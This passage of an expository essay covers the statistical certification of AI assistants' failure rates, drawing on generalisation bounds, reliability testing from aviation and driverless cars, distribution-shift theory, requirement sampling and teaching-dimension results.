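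In practice, reusing a test set has often done less damage than the worst case allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a 2019 analysis that found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a platform where competitors could see their ranking on one test set while a separate one decided the result. Researchers have also followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image collections. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11–14% on the new ImageNet set, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the fall to distribution shift rather than reuse.

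These results are reassuring about rankings and average accuracy, but less so about a claim that p is below 0.1%. Two or three known failures decide whether a test supports such a claim, and a developer can train the model to avoid those particular failures.

### Certificates from the training examples

The company can't train on the labels it puts in a test set. Langford notes that for some learning problems, training on the held-back examples as well would have turned a useless model into a perfect one. A bound computed on the training examples avoids this loss, but it has to allow for every model that training could have chosen.

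The simplest version is the Occam bound. Before seeing the examples, fix a code that gives each possible model its own string of bits. There are at most 2^b models with strings of length b. Any one of them that has p above e fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − e)^n, which is less than exp(−n e). The chance that at least one such model fits by luck is therefore at most 2^b × exp(−n e). Setting this equal to a shows that a b-bit model with no training errors has, with confidence 1 − a,

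p ≤ (b ln 2 + ln(1/a)) / n

The Occam bound works because there are few short strings, so few models get the chance to fit the examples by accident. It does not assume that the world is simple. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* points out that it also doesn't depend on defining a simple rule as one with a short description, though it seems to. Someone who grew up with "grue" could use a code in which grue-like rules are short, and the bound would be just as valid. But the certificate would be useful only if a rule with a short string in that code happened to fit the examples.

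The bound is useless for a large model coded in the obvious way. With eight billion parameters of 16 bits each, b is 128 billion, so a 1% bound requires about 9 trillion labelled examples, all of which the model must get right. With fresh examples, 300 tests without an error are enough for the same bound.

Researchers have made progress by finding much shorter descriptions. A developer who starts from an existing model only has to describe the change, provided that the existing model did not depend on the examples. The usual way to make a small change is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a compact set of additions to them. Lamb and colleagues found that the descriptions are still too long with ordinary LoRA, at 0.8 million to 28 million bits. The resulting bounds on the error rate were vacuous, guaranteeing only that the rate is at most 100%, even with some 300,000 examples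 from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and replies that people have labelled for safety.

Their own variant, LoRA-GT, learns as little as one number per layer of the network, rounds it to two bits, and stores a single scale for all the layers. For an 8-billion-parameter judge with 32 layers, this comes to 80 bits. With 80 bits, 792 examples and no training errors, the Occam formula gives an error bound of about 7.4%. Real judges make errors on their training examples, and their certified error rates on BeaverTails were between 16.9% and 22.6%. The tradeoff was that the judges' measured error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary LoRA.

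These figures limit what such a judge can certify about another model. An assistant's failure rate is at most the rate at which the judge flags its replies plus the judge's own error rate. If a judge with a certified error rate of 16.9% flagged nothing, the company could conclude only that p is below about 17%. BeaverTails dates from 2023, before the judges that Lamb and colleagues adapted to it, so those judges' original training data may have included some of its examples. If so, the certificate does not strictly apply.

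PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds generalise the Occam bound. The tester assigns probabilities to the possible models before seeing the data, in a distribution P, and training then produces a second distribution, Q. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, a measure of how much information it takes to get from one to the other. If Q is a single model with a b-bit description, the penalty is b ln 2, as before. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, Q can cover all of them and the penalty falls, because the weights don't have to be specified to many decimal places. Langford's version of the theorem certifies a model that draws its weights from Q each time it answers. Lamb and colleagues certify a single fixed judge, because that is what people use.

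Zhu and colleagues obtained the first useful bounds of this kind for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model tries problems and a program checks its answers. The penalty depends only on the final model, not on how it was found, so they first train a large set of weights on the task, then train a tiny set to imitate the result. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between about 440,000 and 2.5 million problems each, the certified accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model was 6–11% below its measured accuracy and 9–51% above the model's accuracy before training.

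A developer with very little data can also combine existing models. *Model merging is secretly certifiable* (2026) reports non-trivial guarantees from as few as 100 examples, for models including the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B. Only the way of combining the models has to be learned from the examples, so the gap between training and certified performance does not grow with network size.

Whole language models trained from scratch need a different approach. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derived bounds that depend partly on how much performance a model loses when its weights are rounded. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) improves on these bounds by describing the training process instead of the weights. A student model repeatedly generates candidate passages of text using a known random seed, a teacher model picks one, and the student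 trains on it. Anyone who knows the seed can rebuild the student exactly from the list of picks, so the list is a complete description of the student. Each pick takes few bits to record when the student already resembles the teacher. The description comes to roughly one bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the number of bits per parameter falls as models grow. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit rounding, even if rounding is assumed to cause no loss in performance.

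The loss in those bounds is the error in predicting the next token of ordinary text. The bounds help to explain why large models generalise, but they do not certify that the models' replies are acceptable, because a model that accurately predicts a racist tirade scores well.

A company that wants to certify one finished model can usually get a stronger result with less effort from fresh examples than from training examples. Testing a judge on 10,000 held-out examples would bound its error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points of the observed rate. Bounds from training examples are most useful when labels are too scarce to hold any back, or when the aim is to understand why training worked.

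### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced the limits of failure-free tests long before language models existed. Regulators have asked that catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three. That is about 342,000 years for one system, or 342 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

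Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined two ways around this. The first is to use reliability-growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix faults. Butler and Finelli concluded that these models also need excessive testing to reach such low rates. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the versions' outputs by vote. If each of two versions fails once in 10,000 uses, and they fail independently, both fail together only once in 100 million. But experiments had shown that separately written versions tend to fail on the same inputs, and confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as measuring the whole system. The same objection applies to an assistant monitored by a second model. Their failure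 rates can't simply be multiplied, because conversations that make the assistant fail may also make the monitor fail.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An observer who begins with very little idea of a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it only about a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. A similar result holds for discrete tests. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally probable beforehand, the chance that the next m tests are clean after n clean ones is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). For the company with 1,000 clean conversations, the chance that the next 1,000 are also clean is 1,001 / 2,001, or about 50%. Stronger conclusions require stronger initial beliefs, and Littlewood and Strigini argued that anyone who ends a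 feasible test convinced of ultra-high reliability must have been nearly convinced before it began.

Language models are much quicker to test than aircraft. A company could run a million conversations in a short time, and finding no failures would lower the bound to 3 in a million. The practical limit is labelling, since people can't carefully read a million conversations, and an automated judge that can't recognise a kind of failure will miss it every time.

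### A driving record as evidence

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, starting from the American traffic rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, which follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths.

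Waymo has now covered roughly the first of these distances. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported that November. Injury crashes are common enough that a reduction this large is very unlikely to be luck. Kalra and Paddock put the national rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause about 200 injuries over such a distance.

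The same miles are much weaker evidence about deaths. Even a record with no fatalities would only just establish that the cars are no deadlier than the national average. In January 2025, however, a speeding car hit a group of vehicles stopped in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. A tester could reasonably exclude this death because the Waymo was not at fault, but the national figure includes deaths in which one of the drivers was blameless. Counting one death raises the distance needed to match the national average with confidence from 275 to 435 million miles.

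The national average also includes rural highways and drunk drivers. Waymo operates in selected cities and has changed its software many times. Its record therefore supports a claim about average injury risk for the mix of roads and software versions that produced the miles, but does not establish good behaviour in every environment. Fortune reported that California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026, after several entered a construction closure.

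### A prior chance of perfection

Conservative Bayesian inference aims to support stronger claims than failure-free tests could alone by combining them with other evidence, such as a simple design or a partial proof. Most assessors cannot honestly state starting probabilities for every possible p, but they may be able to defend one statement, such as a 50% chance that a program contains no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, start from such a statement and distribute the remaining probability to give the most pessimistic prediction.

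A prior with two points shows how this works. Let the model be perfect with probability c, and otherwise let it fail at the rate p = 0.001. A perfect model always passes n tests, and an imperfect one passes with probability (1 − p)^n, so by Bayes' rule

probability of perfection after n clean tests = c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n)

After 1,000 tests without a failure, (1 − p)^n is about 0.37. A starting probability of 0.5 that the model is perfect rises to 0.73, and one of 0.9 rises to 0.96. The chance that the next test fails is then about 1 in 3,700 in the first case and 1 in 25,000 in the second. A model with a 73% chance of perfection has at least a 73% chance of never failing, however long people use it. Without a chance of perfection, the predicted probability of no failures keeps falling towards zero as use continues.

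Assuming p = 0.001 gives close to the worst-case chance that the next test fails. After 1,000 clean tests, starting from a 0.5 probability of perfection, the worst case is p ≈ 0.0013, which gives a chance of 1 in 3,600. The same assumption is not cautious for estimating the probability of perfection. If an imperfect model would fail only once in a million conversations, 1,000 clean tests barely distinguish it from a perfect one, and the probability of perfection rises from 0.5 to only 0.50025. The tests therefore add almost no support for a claim that the model is correct on every input, and an assessor who wants to make that claim has to rely on the starting figure.

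That figure is hard to defend for a chat assistant. A small shutdown program for a reactor might plausibly contain no faults, but every large language model so far has produced unacceptable replies to some inputs. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars and started from the weaker belief that the failure rate is probably below some very small value. This is more realistic, but an assessor must still justify both the value and the probability.

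### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

A company that has found some failures will want to know how many other kinds remain. Good (1953) published an answer in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is

number of kinds seen exactly once / n

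To see why, we can draw n + 1 conversations and set one aside at random. That conversation shows a new kind of failure only if none of the others shows the same kind, so the chance is the expected number of kinds that occur exactly once among the n + 1, divided by n + 1. The published formula uses the n conversations already collected instead, which makes little difference when n is large.

Suppose 12 of the company's 1,000 conversations had been bad: five with invented citations, three with wrong drug doses, and four with problems that each appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is 4/1000, or 0.4%. The overall failure rate is about 1.2%, so around a third of future failures should be of kinds the company hasn't seen. Fixing the citations and doses would not prevent these. The estimate is rough because it is based on only four cases,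 and it depends on how finely the staff sort failures into kinds. It also covers only the next conversation, and predicting the rarest failures in the next million requires further assumptions.

With no failures in the sample, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic, so the company should use the rule of three instead. It can still apply Good–Turing to conversation topics. If 60 topics came up exactly once in the 1,000 conversations, about 6% of future conversations will be on topics missing from the sample. The assistant could fail in 5% of those conversations without exceeding the 0.3% bound on its average failure rate.

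## Sampling across many environments and requirements

The company's bound of 0.3% holds for the distribution it sampled. Suppose its 1,000 conversations came from volunteers in a trial, and the company then releases the assistant to the public. To say anything about the public's conversations, it needs either a limit on how much they differ from the volunteers' or a sample that covers many environments.

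### Error under distribution shift

The simplest bound assumes that any given conversation is as likely to go wrong in public use as in the trial, so that only the mix of conversations changes. Then

deployment failure rate ≤ test failure rate + total variation distance

where the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. If 5% of public conversations are of a kind that the volunteers never had, and the rest follow the volunteers' distribution, the distance is 5%. All the new conversations could fail, so the company can claim only that p is at most 5.3%.

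*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) starts from a similar bound and identifies two problems with it. First, nobody can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, almost every conversation is unique, so two samples of conversations will have hardly any in common even if they come from the same distribution. Second, the distance counts every change in the inputs, including changes that don't affect the errors of the models under consideration.

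Their solution is to measure only the changes that matter to a hypothesis class. The theory concerns classifiers, so it applies most directly to a judge that sorts replies into acceptable and unacceptable. Let D be the largest change, from testing to deployment, in how often any two judges in the class disagree. Let λ, the joint error, be the lowest sum of test error and deployment error that any single judge in the class achieves. Then every judge in the class satisfies

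deployment error ≤ test error + D + λ

To see why, call the judge that achieves λ the reference judge. In deployment, the company's judge is wrong only where it disagrees with the reference judge or where the reference judge is wrong. The two disagree at most D more often in deployment than in testing, and in testing they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these errors and D gives the bound.

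The company can estimate D without labels by training a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs. If even the best classifier of a suitable kind does little better than chance, D is small. But λ depends on the correct labels in deployment, and Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that it generally can't be estimated without them. Suppose the assistant tells users that they may record a phone call without informing the other person, which is correct in some American states and wrong in others. If the volunteers lived in states where it is correct, the public lives in states where it is wrong, and nobody mentions where they are, the same conversation needs a different label in deployment. No judge can label it correctly in both settings, and the unlabelled conversations from the two look exactly alike.

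A richer class does not remove the difficulty. A class that contains every possible judge has a small λ whenever one labelling rule fits both distributions, but its D is again the total variation distance. A small class has a smaller D, which is easier to estimate, but it may contain no judge that does well on both distributions.

Stavropoulos has recently tightened the bound. If the best judge in the class is wrong 3% of the time in both testing and deployment, λ is 6%, and a judge that matches it in testing gets a bound of 9% + D. Stavropoulos shows how to train a judge with a bound of 6% + D, plus a small sampling error. The method is to find a judge that disagrees with each other judge f in deployment no more often than f is wrong in testing. The trained judge's deployment error is then at most the sum of the best judge's test and deployment errors, which is λ. The new bound still contains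 λ, which earlier work had shown no method can avoid in the worst case.

### Certifying or abstaining

A company could also decline to certify anything when the deployment inputs look too different from the test inputs. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) formally defined this approach in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. An algorithm receives labelled examples from the test distribution and unlabelled inputs from deployment, then either rejects or returns a classifier. Any classifier it returns must have deployment error of at most e, except with probability a. Always rejecting would meet this condition, so the definition also requires an algorithm to return a classifier with probability at least 1 − a when the two distributions are the same.

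A one-dimensional case shows how such an algorithm can work. Suppose each input is a number and the correct label changes at an unknown cutoff. The labelled examples show that the cutoff lies between 4.9 and 5.1. If only 1% of deployment inputs fall in that gap, any cutoff inside it gives at most 1% error in deployment, however much the inputs have shifted elsewhere. If 30% fall in the gap, the algorithm rejects.

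A second method compares moments, which are averages of the input's coordinates and of products of those coordinates. If the moments match up to some degree, every polynomial up to that degree has nearly the same average in testing and deployment. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so two polynomials that nearly agree in testing also nearly agree in deployment. The method therefore works for classes of models that low-degree polynomials approximate closely enough. These include half-spaces (classifiers with a flat boundary), decision trees and shallow logical formulas.

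These guarantees assume nothing about the deployment inputs, but they need the test inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian or uniformly random bits. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that, if certain problems are as hard as is widely believed, efficient algorithms need some such assumption even for half-spaces. It also proves that an algorithm for rejecting a whole deployment distribution can be converted efficiently into one that rejects individual inputs. The converted algorithm rejects few test inputs and rarely accepts an input and then gets it wrong, but it may reject nearly everything if deployment is very different from testing.

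Testers can usually choose their inputs. The 2026 paper shows that an algorithm that can request labels for inputs of its choice, before it sees the deployment inputs, can learn half-spaces efficiently whatever the test distribution is. But half-spaces are a far simpler class than the set of functions a language model can compute. The certificate also assumes that one function in the class correctly labels both the labelled examples and the deployment inputs. Without that assumption, the error guarantee grows in proportion to λ, and the 2023 paper proves that no algorithm can do better.

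### One sample for many environments

The company can avoid depending on λ by collecting labels from every environment where people will use the assistant. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) gives the number of examples this takes when the tester knows all m environments in advance and wants to estimate the failure rate in each to within e.

If the environments have nothing in common, the tester needs on the order of m/e² examples. The proof gives each environment a single input that appears in no other. Results on one input give no information about the rest, so the tester has to estimate m separate failure rates, each of which takes on the order of 1/e² examples. Estimating only the highest failure rate doesn't avoid this, because any of the environments could have it. With 100 environments, e = 0.05 and a = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives 1,659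 examples for each, or 165,900 in all. A single environment would need only 738, because the tester would not have to divide the 5% chance of error among 100 estimates.

Environments that overlap can share examples. The tester draws inputs from one proposal distribution, then adjusts each result for how much more or less common that input is in the environment of interest. The adjustment is a weight,

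w = probability of the input in the environment ÷ probability of the input in the proposal

The tester multiplies each result by its weight, w, and averages the products. An input's proposal probability times w is its probability in the environment, so the average equals the failure rate in that environment, apart from sampling noise. The tester can use the same sample for every environment by changing the weights.

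For example, suppose that an office and a clinic will both use the assistant. At the office, 80% of conversations are routine and 20% are medical, and at the clinic these shares are reversed. The company tests 500 conversations of each kind and finds 5 failures among the routine ones and 40 among the medical ones. For the office, routine conversations have a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and medical ones a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The estimated failure rate is

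(5 × 1.6 + 40 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 2.4%

For the clinic the weights swap, and the estimate is (5 × 0.4 + 40 × 1.6) / 1,000 = 6.6%.

Large weights make the estimate noisy, since a single failure can then move it a long way. If losses are between 0 and 1, the variance of a weighted result is at most the average of w² under the proposal. The chi-squared divergence of the environment from the proposal is this average minus 1. In the example, it is (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 − 1 = 0.36 for both environments. The chi-squared radius V is the largest divergence among the environments when the tester uses the proposal that makes this largest value as small as possible. Wu and colleagues prove that a sample on the order of

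(1 + V) ln(m/a) / e²

is enough for all m environments. Their method splits the sample into blocks, computes the weighted average in each and takes the median, so that a few huge weights can spoil only a few blocks.

The saving can be very large. Suppose there are 100 environments, each containing half the inputs in one collection, all equally common. If the tester draws uniformly from the whole collection, every weight is either 0 or 2, and V is at most 1. Because no weight exceeds 2, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the weighted results and gives a total of 6,636 examples, compared with 165,900 for separate tests. With 10,000 such environments, the total rises to only 10,320, compared with 25.8 million for separate tests. This small increase comes from a factor of ln m, which Wu and colleagues prove is sometimes necessary even when V is at most 1.

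With no overlap, V is m − 1, and the saving disappears. A rare condition can also make V large. If 1% of a carmaker's test drives are in snow and one customer drives only in snow, each snowy drive has a weight of 100 and the divergence is 99, because only one test drive in 100 is relevant to that customer.

The method extends to infinitely many environments when each is close in total variation to a member of some finite list, which seems to help with the infinite families that Dalrymple wanted to cover. However, Wu and colleagues assume that the tester fully knows the environments, and computing the weights requires the probability of every tested input in each one. Nobody knows the probability of a particular conversation in a particular clinic. The office-and-clinic calculation avoided this by using the shares of two broad kinds of conversation, but it is correct only if the model fails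 as often in medical conversations at the office as in those at the clinic. Clinicians may well ask harder questions, and the tester could not detect the difference in failure rates from the unlabelled shares.

The tester also needs to know how likely each input was to enter the sample. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a benchmark designer can draw items with known probabilities, but that conversations from real use often reach a human grader because of a complaint or a flag. The resulting bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and nobody can detect it from the labels alone. Yet benchmark designers seldom sample at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used any random sampling of items and only 7.0% used it exclusively.

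### Sampling the requirements themselves

Testers often lack a complete list of requirements to test. In their Aligned-PAC framework, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore sample the requirements as well as the examples. The tester draws m requirements at random from a large imagined population, then draws k examples for each. The aim is a model that is unlikely to violate a randomly drawn requirement.

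A developer who has trained a model on some requirements will want to know whether its success extends to the others. Define the excess on a requirement as the amount by which the model's expected loss is above the threshold, or zero if it is at or below it. The misalignment gap is

average squared excess over the population − average squared excess over the training requirements

A large gap means the model's performance on the training requirements overstates its performance on others. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also does well on the training requirements, since a model that does equally badly on all requirements has a gap of zero.

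The simplest way to estimate the gap is to test every sampled requirement with the same number of examples. The paper proves that m = 8 ln(4/a)/e² requirements from the population, the same number of draws from the training requirements, and k = 1/e fresh examples for each are enough to estimate the gap to within e. When e and a are both 0.05, this comes to 14,023 requirements from the population and 560,920 examples in all. The result is less precise than it looks, because e refers to squared excess. A model that exceeded every threshold by 0.22 would have an average squared excess of about 0.05. To detect a model that exceeds every threshold by 0.05, e has to be 0.0025, which takes 5.6 million requirements from the population.

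The total number of examples grows as 1/e³ because small samples bias the estimate upwards. Suppose a requirement has a threshold of 0.5 and the model's true loss is exactly 0.5, so the excess is zero. In a sample of k pass-or-fail results, the observed loss will be too high about as often as too low. The high results count as violations, but the low ones don't cancel them. The average squared excess is therefore 1/(8k), and testing more requirements doesn't reduce it.

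A multilevel estimator removes most of this bias with fewer examples. It first scores many requirements using one example each. It then draws fresh requirements, scores each using two examples together, and subtracts the average of the two scores that the examples give separately. The average difference estimates how much the score changes when the number of examples doubles. The estimator repeats this with four examples, eight and so on, and adds the average differences to the average score from the first step. The later differences are small and vary little, so a few requirements are enough to estimate their averages, and the total number of examples grows only as 1/e².

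The paper also proves a matching lower bound. In the worst case, any method needs on the order of ln(1/a)/e² examples and a similar number of new requirements, even if the tester is told the model's exact score on every requirement drawn. The multilevel estimator is therefore as good as possible up to a constant factor, but that factor is large. With the constants in the proof, the estimator needs about 17 million examples at e = 0.05, some 30 times as many as the simple method, and it needs fewer than the simple method only when e is below about 0.0015. Less cautious constants might do much better, but I don't expect a company to gain from the multilevel estimator at the accuracies its budget allows.

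### A certificate with a margin

A company that only needs to know whether most requirements are satisfied can use a much smaller test. It draws m requirements and k examples for each, and accepts the model only if the average loss on every sampled requirement is at or below the threshold. If the model passes, the company can be confident that at most a share e of the requirements in the population have a true loss more than g above the threshold. The margin g is needed because no finite sample can distinguish a loss slightly above the threshold from one slightly below it.

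The proof has two steps. By Hoeffding's inequality, a requirement that the model violates by more than g still passes with probability at most exp(−2kg²). Setting k = ln 2/(2g²) makes this at most one half. If more than a share e of requirements are violated by this much, each draw then has a probability of at least e/2 of exposing a violation, so the probability that all m pass is at most

(1 − e/2)^m ≤ exp(−m e/2)

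This is at most a when m = 2 ln(1/a)/e. With e = 0.05, g = 0.1 and a = 0.05, the company needs k = 35 examples for each of m = 120 requirements, or 4,200 in all.

Writing a requirement usually takes more work than collecting another example for it, so the company may prefer fewer requirements and more examples. With 100 examples each, 70 requirements are enough, for a total of 7,000 examples. Even with unlimited examples, the company would still need about 60 requirements, which is the number the rule of three gives when applied to requirements instead of conversations.

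The company's choice of margin, g, matters because the certificate would still hold if the model violated every requirement by slightly less than g. If a requirement allows a failure rate of 1%, g = 0.1 permits up to 11%. Reducing g to 0.01 raises the number of examples needed under the general formula to 3,466 for each requirement.

Good models can also fail the test. Suppose the threshold for every requirement is a 10% failure rate and the model's true rate is 2% on each. With 35 examples per requirement, the model passes a requirement if it fails at most three, which happens about 99.5% of the time. But it passes all 120 requirements only about 54% of the time. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass all 120 about 95% of the time. As with any repeated test, the company can't respond to a failure by drawing new samples until the model passes.

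The certificate does not guarantee the model's behaviour in every environment, since the model may violate up to 5% of requirements by any amount. If the population contains one requirement about suicide among 1,000 others, the sample of 120 will probably miss it, and the model could fail it completely without invalidating the certificate. The company can give such a requirement more weight in the population or test it separately.

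### Learning from requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a method for training a model to satisfy its requirements. In each round, the developer trains a model on a weighted mixture of requirements, tests it on fresh examples, and raises the weights of the requirements it did worst on. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random each time it runs. This system provably satisfies all the training requirements if a single model could satisfy them all with some margin and if training reliably finds a good model for every set of weights.

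The second assumption is strong for neural networks, and the guarantee takes a lot of training. For 120 requirements, a = 0.05 and an average margin of 0.1 in each round, the bound is about 25,000 rounds, each of which trains a model. That many rounds are sufficient but may not be necessary, and a developer would presumably stop much sooner and rely on the validation test.

The paper's main open question is how many training requirements a developer needs before a model that satisfies them will also satisfy new ones. Neither the training method nor the certificate resolves this. The certificate doesn't depend on the answer, because the model is fixed before the test requirements are drawn. An Occam-style count gives an answer for a finite hypothesis class, but such counts are usually too loose to be useful for large neural networks. A developer can therefore find out whether a finished model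 generalises across requirements, but can't predict this from the number of requirements used in training.

### Who could draw the requirements

All of these guarantees are relative to a population of requirements, which somebody has to choose because there is no list of what people want to sample from at random. A certificate for a population with thousands of requirements about polite phrasing and two about medical doses would be valid but of little value.

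Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements from a description of the intended behaviour. If the agent is fixed and uses independent randomness for each requirement, its outputs have a definite distribution and the theorems apply. But the agent may have the same blind spots as the model under test, particularly if they were trained similarly. An agent that studied the model's failures might write more revealing requirements, but the theorems do not cover requirements that depend on earlier results.

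One can also sample people. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models a collective decision as an inference from randomly drawn pairs, each consisting of an issue and one person's preference about it. For yes-or-no issues, the policy that agrees with the most sampled preferences does nearly as well for the whole population as the best available policy, with enough pairs. The number of pairs needed grows with the flexibility of the set of possible policies.

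Drawing people at random is feasible, as juries show. Drawing issues is harder, because the model needs a "saliency distribution", which gives the importance of each issue, as an input. Someone still has to decide how much a medical error matters compared with a rude reply. When issues have three or more possible outcomes, Qiu also proves theorems related to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which states that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Even a perfect sample of opinions may therefore not settle what the requirement should be. This is a practical concern for safety tests. Bean and colleagues found that alignment benchmarks often target concepts with contested definitions, such as harmlessness.

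I think the most defensible approach is to draw people at random from those the assistant will affect, ask each for a requirement, and publish the procedure with the certificate. The company could then use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how complete its collection is. If 120 people each gave a requirement, and 30 of those requirements were of a kind nobody else mentioned, the next person would have about a 25% chance of raising something new. The estimate would leave out requirements that nobody would think to mention, because they could never enter the sample.

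## Theorems on the smallest set of examples that fixes a function

Random samples can miss rare failures, so a company that wants to claim its assistant is correct on every input also needs to know something about which functions the model could be computing. In most of the theorems below, each input has one correct output, and the hypothesis class is a known set of functions. A certifying set is a set of labelled examples that only one function in the class fits. If a model in the class gives the correct outputs on a certifying set for the correct function, it must compute that function, so it is also correct on every untested input.

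### When a few examples are enough

Suppose a tester knows that a function is a polynomial of degree at most d, such as a straight line (d = 1) or a parabola (d = 2). Its values at any d + 1 points then fix it. If two different polynomials of this kind agreed at d + 1 points, their difference would be a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d with d + 1 roots, which is impossible. Three correct values therefore certify a parabola at every other point.

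Thresholds are even easier. Imagine a filter that gives each message a whole-number risk score from 0 to 1,000 and blocks every message above some cutoff. If the company wants to block scores of 701 and up, it needs only two tests. Any such filter that allows 700 and blocks 701 must also treat every other score correctly. Someone looking for an unknown cutoff would need about ten tests, halving the range each time. Checking takes fewer tests because the tester already knows the right cutoff and can test the scores on either side of it.

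*Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives a formula for conjunctions, which are rules that accept an input when every feature on some list has its required value. If r of b features are on the list, min(r + 2, b + 1) examples certify the rule. For example, suppose an assistant should release a medical record only if the requester is logged in, is a clinician and treats the patient. Each request has 100 yes-or-no features, including these three. The tester writes two requests that meet all three conditions but have opposite values for the other 97 features. If the assistant accepts both, none of those 97 features can be a condition. Three more requests each break only one condition, a different one each time. If the assistant refuses them, all three conditions must be in its rule. These five examples determine the assistant's decision on all 2^100 possible requests, provided that its rule is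 a conjunction.

Wu and colleagues mention parity functions, which output whether an odd number of the bits in a chosen subset are 1. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss a wrong one about one time in a million.

A wrong polynomial or parity function errs on so many inputs that almost any tests will expose it. A wrong threshold or conjunction may err on very few inputs, but the tester knows which inputs to check. Certification requires many examples when errors can be rare and could occur anywhere.

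### When every label is necessary

Suppose a class contains the correct function and, for each of N inputs, a function that errs on that input alone. Each correct answer rules out only one faulty function, so a certifying set for the correct function must contain all N inputs. But a single example can certify any faulty function, because no other function in the class makes the same error.

Goldman and Kearns, in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced a measure of this difficulty called the teaching dimension. A teacher knows the target function and picks examples that single it out from the rest of the class. The teaching dimension is the number of examples the teacher needs for the function that requires the most. It is 3 for polynomials of degree at most two and N for the class with isolated errors.

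Other functions in the same class can be much easier to certify. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) proves that every finite class contains a function with a certifying set no larger than the base-2 logarithm of the size of the class, rounded up. A tester can find such a function by repeatedly picking an input on which the remaining functions disagree and keeping those that give the less common answer, until one is left. Each step removes at least half of the remaining functions. However, the tester can't choose which function is left. In the class with isolated errors, the procedure stops after one step at a faulty function.

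### One spare gate

The main theorem in Back de Luca and Fountoulakis shows that allowing one extra gate in a threshold circuit can turn an easy certification problem into one that requires testing every input. A threshold gate multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a cutoff and 0 otherwise. A threshold circuit feeds b input bits through a network of these gates to one output gate. For any function that a circuit with s gates can compute, if the tester knows only that the model is a circuit with at most s + 1 gates, and the class allows paths through at least two gates, then the certifying set must contain all 2^b inputs.

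The proof builds a faulty circuit for each input. Suppose b = 3 and the chosen input is 101. A gate that computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ and has a cutoff of 2 outputs 1 for 101 and 0 for every other input. The proof connects this gate to the output gate with a weight large enough to determine the circuit's output on 101, and chooses the weight's sign to make that output wrong. On every other input the new gate contributes 0, so the circuit's output doesn't change. The same construction works for inputs of any length, so for each input the larger class contains a circuit that is wrong only on that input.

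Without the spare gate, relatively few examples may have been enough to certify the function. One function in the paper outputs 1 when exactly one of its b bits is 1 or when all of them are, and computing it takes two gates. Among two-gate circuits, its smallest certifying set consists of the inputs with 0, 1, 2, b − 1 or b ones, which is 5,152 examples for 100 bits. If the circuit could have three gates, the tester would need all 2^100 inputs, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

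The construction needs more spare gates when each gate takes only two inputs. It then uses up to 2j + 2 extra gates to recognise a pattern of j bits and override the output. With 22 spare gates and slightly longer paths, it gives a lower bound of 2^10, or 1,024, on the number of examples needed to fix the function.

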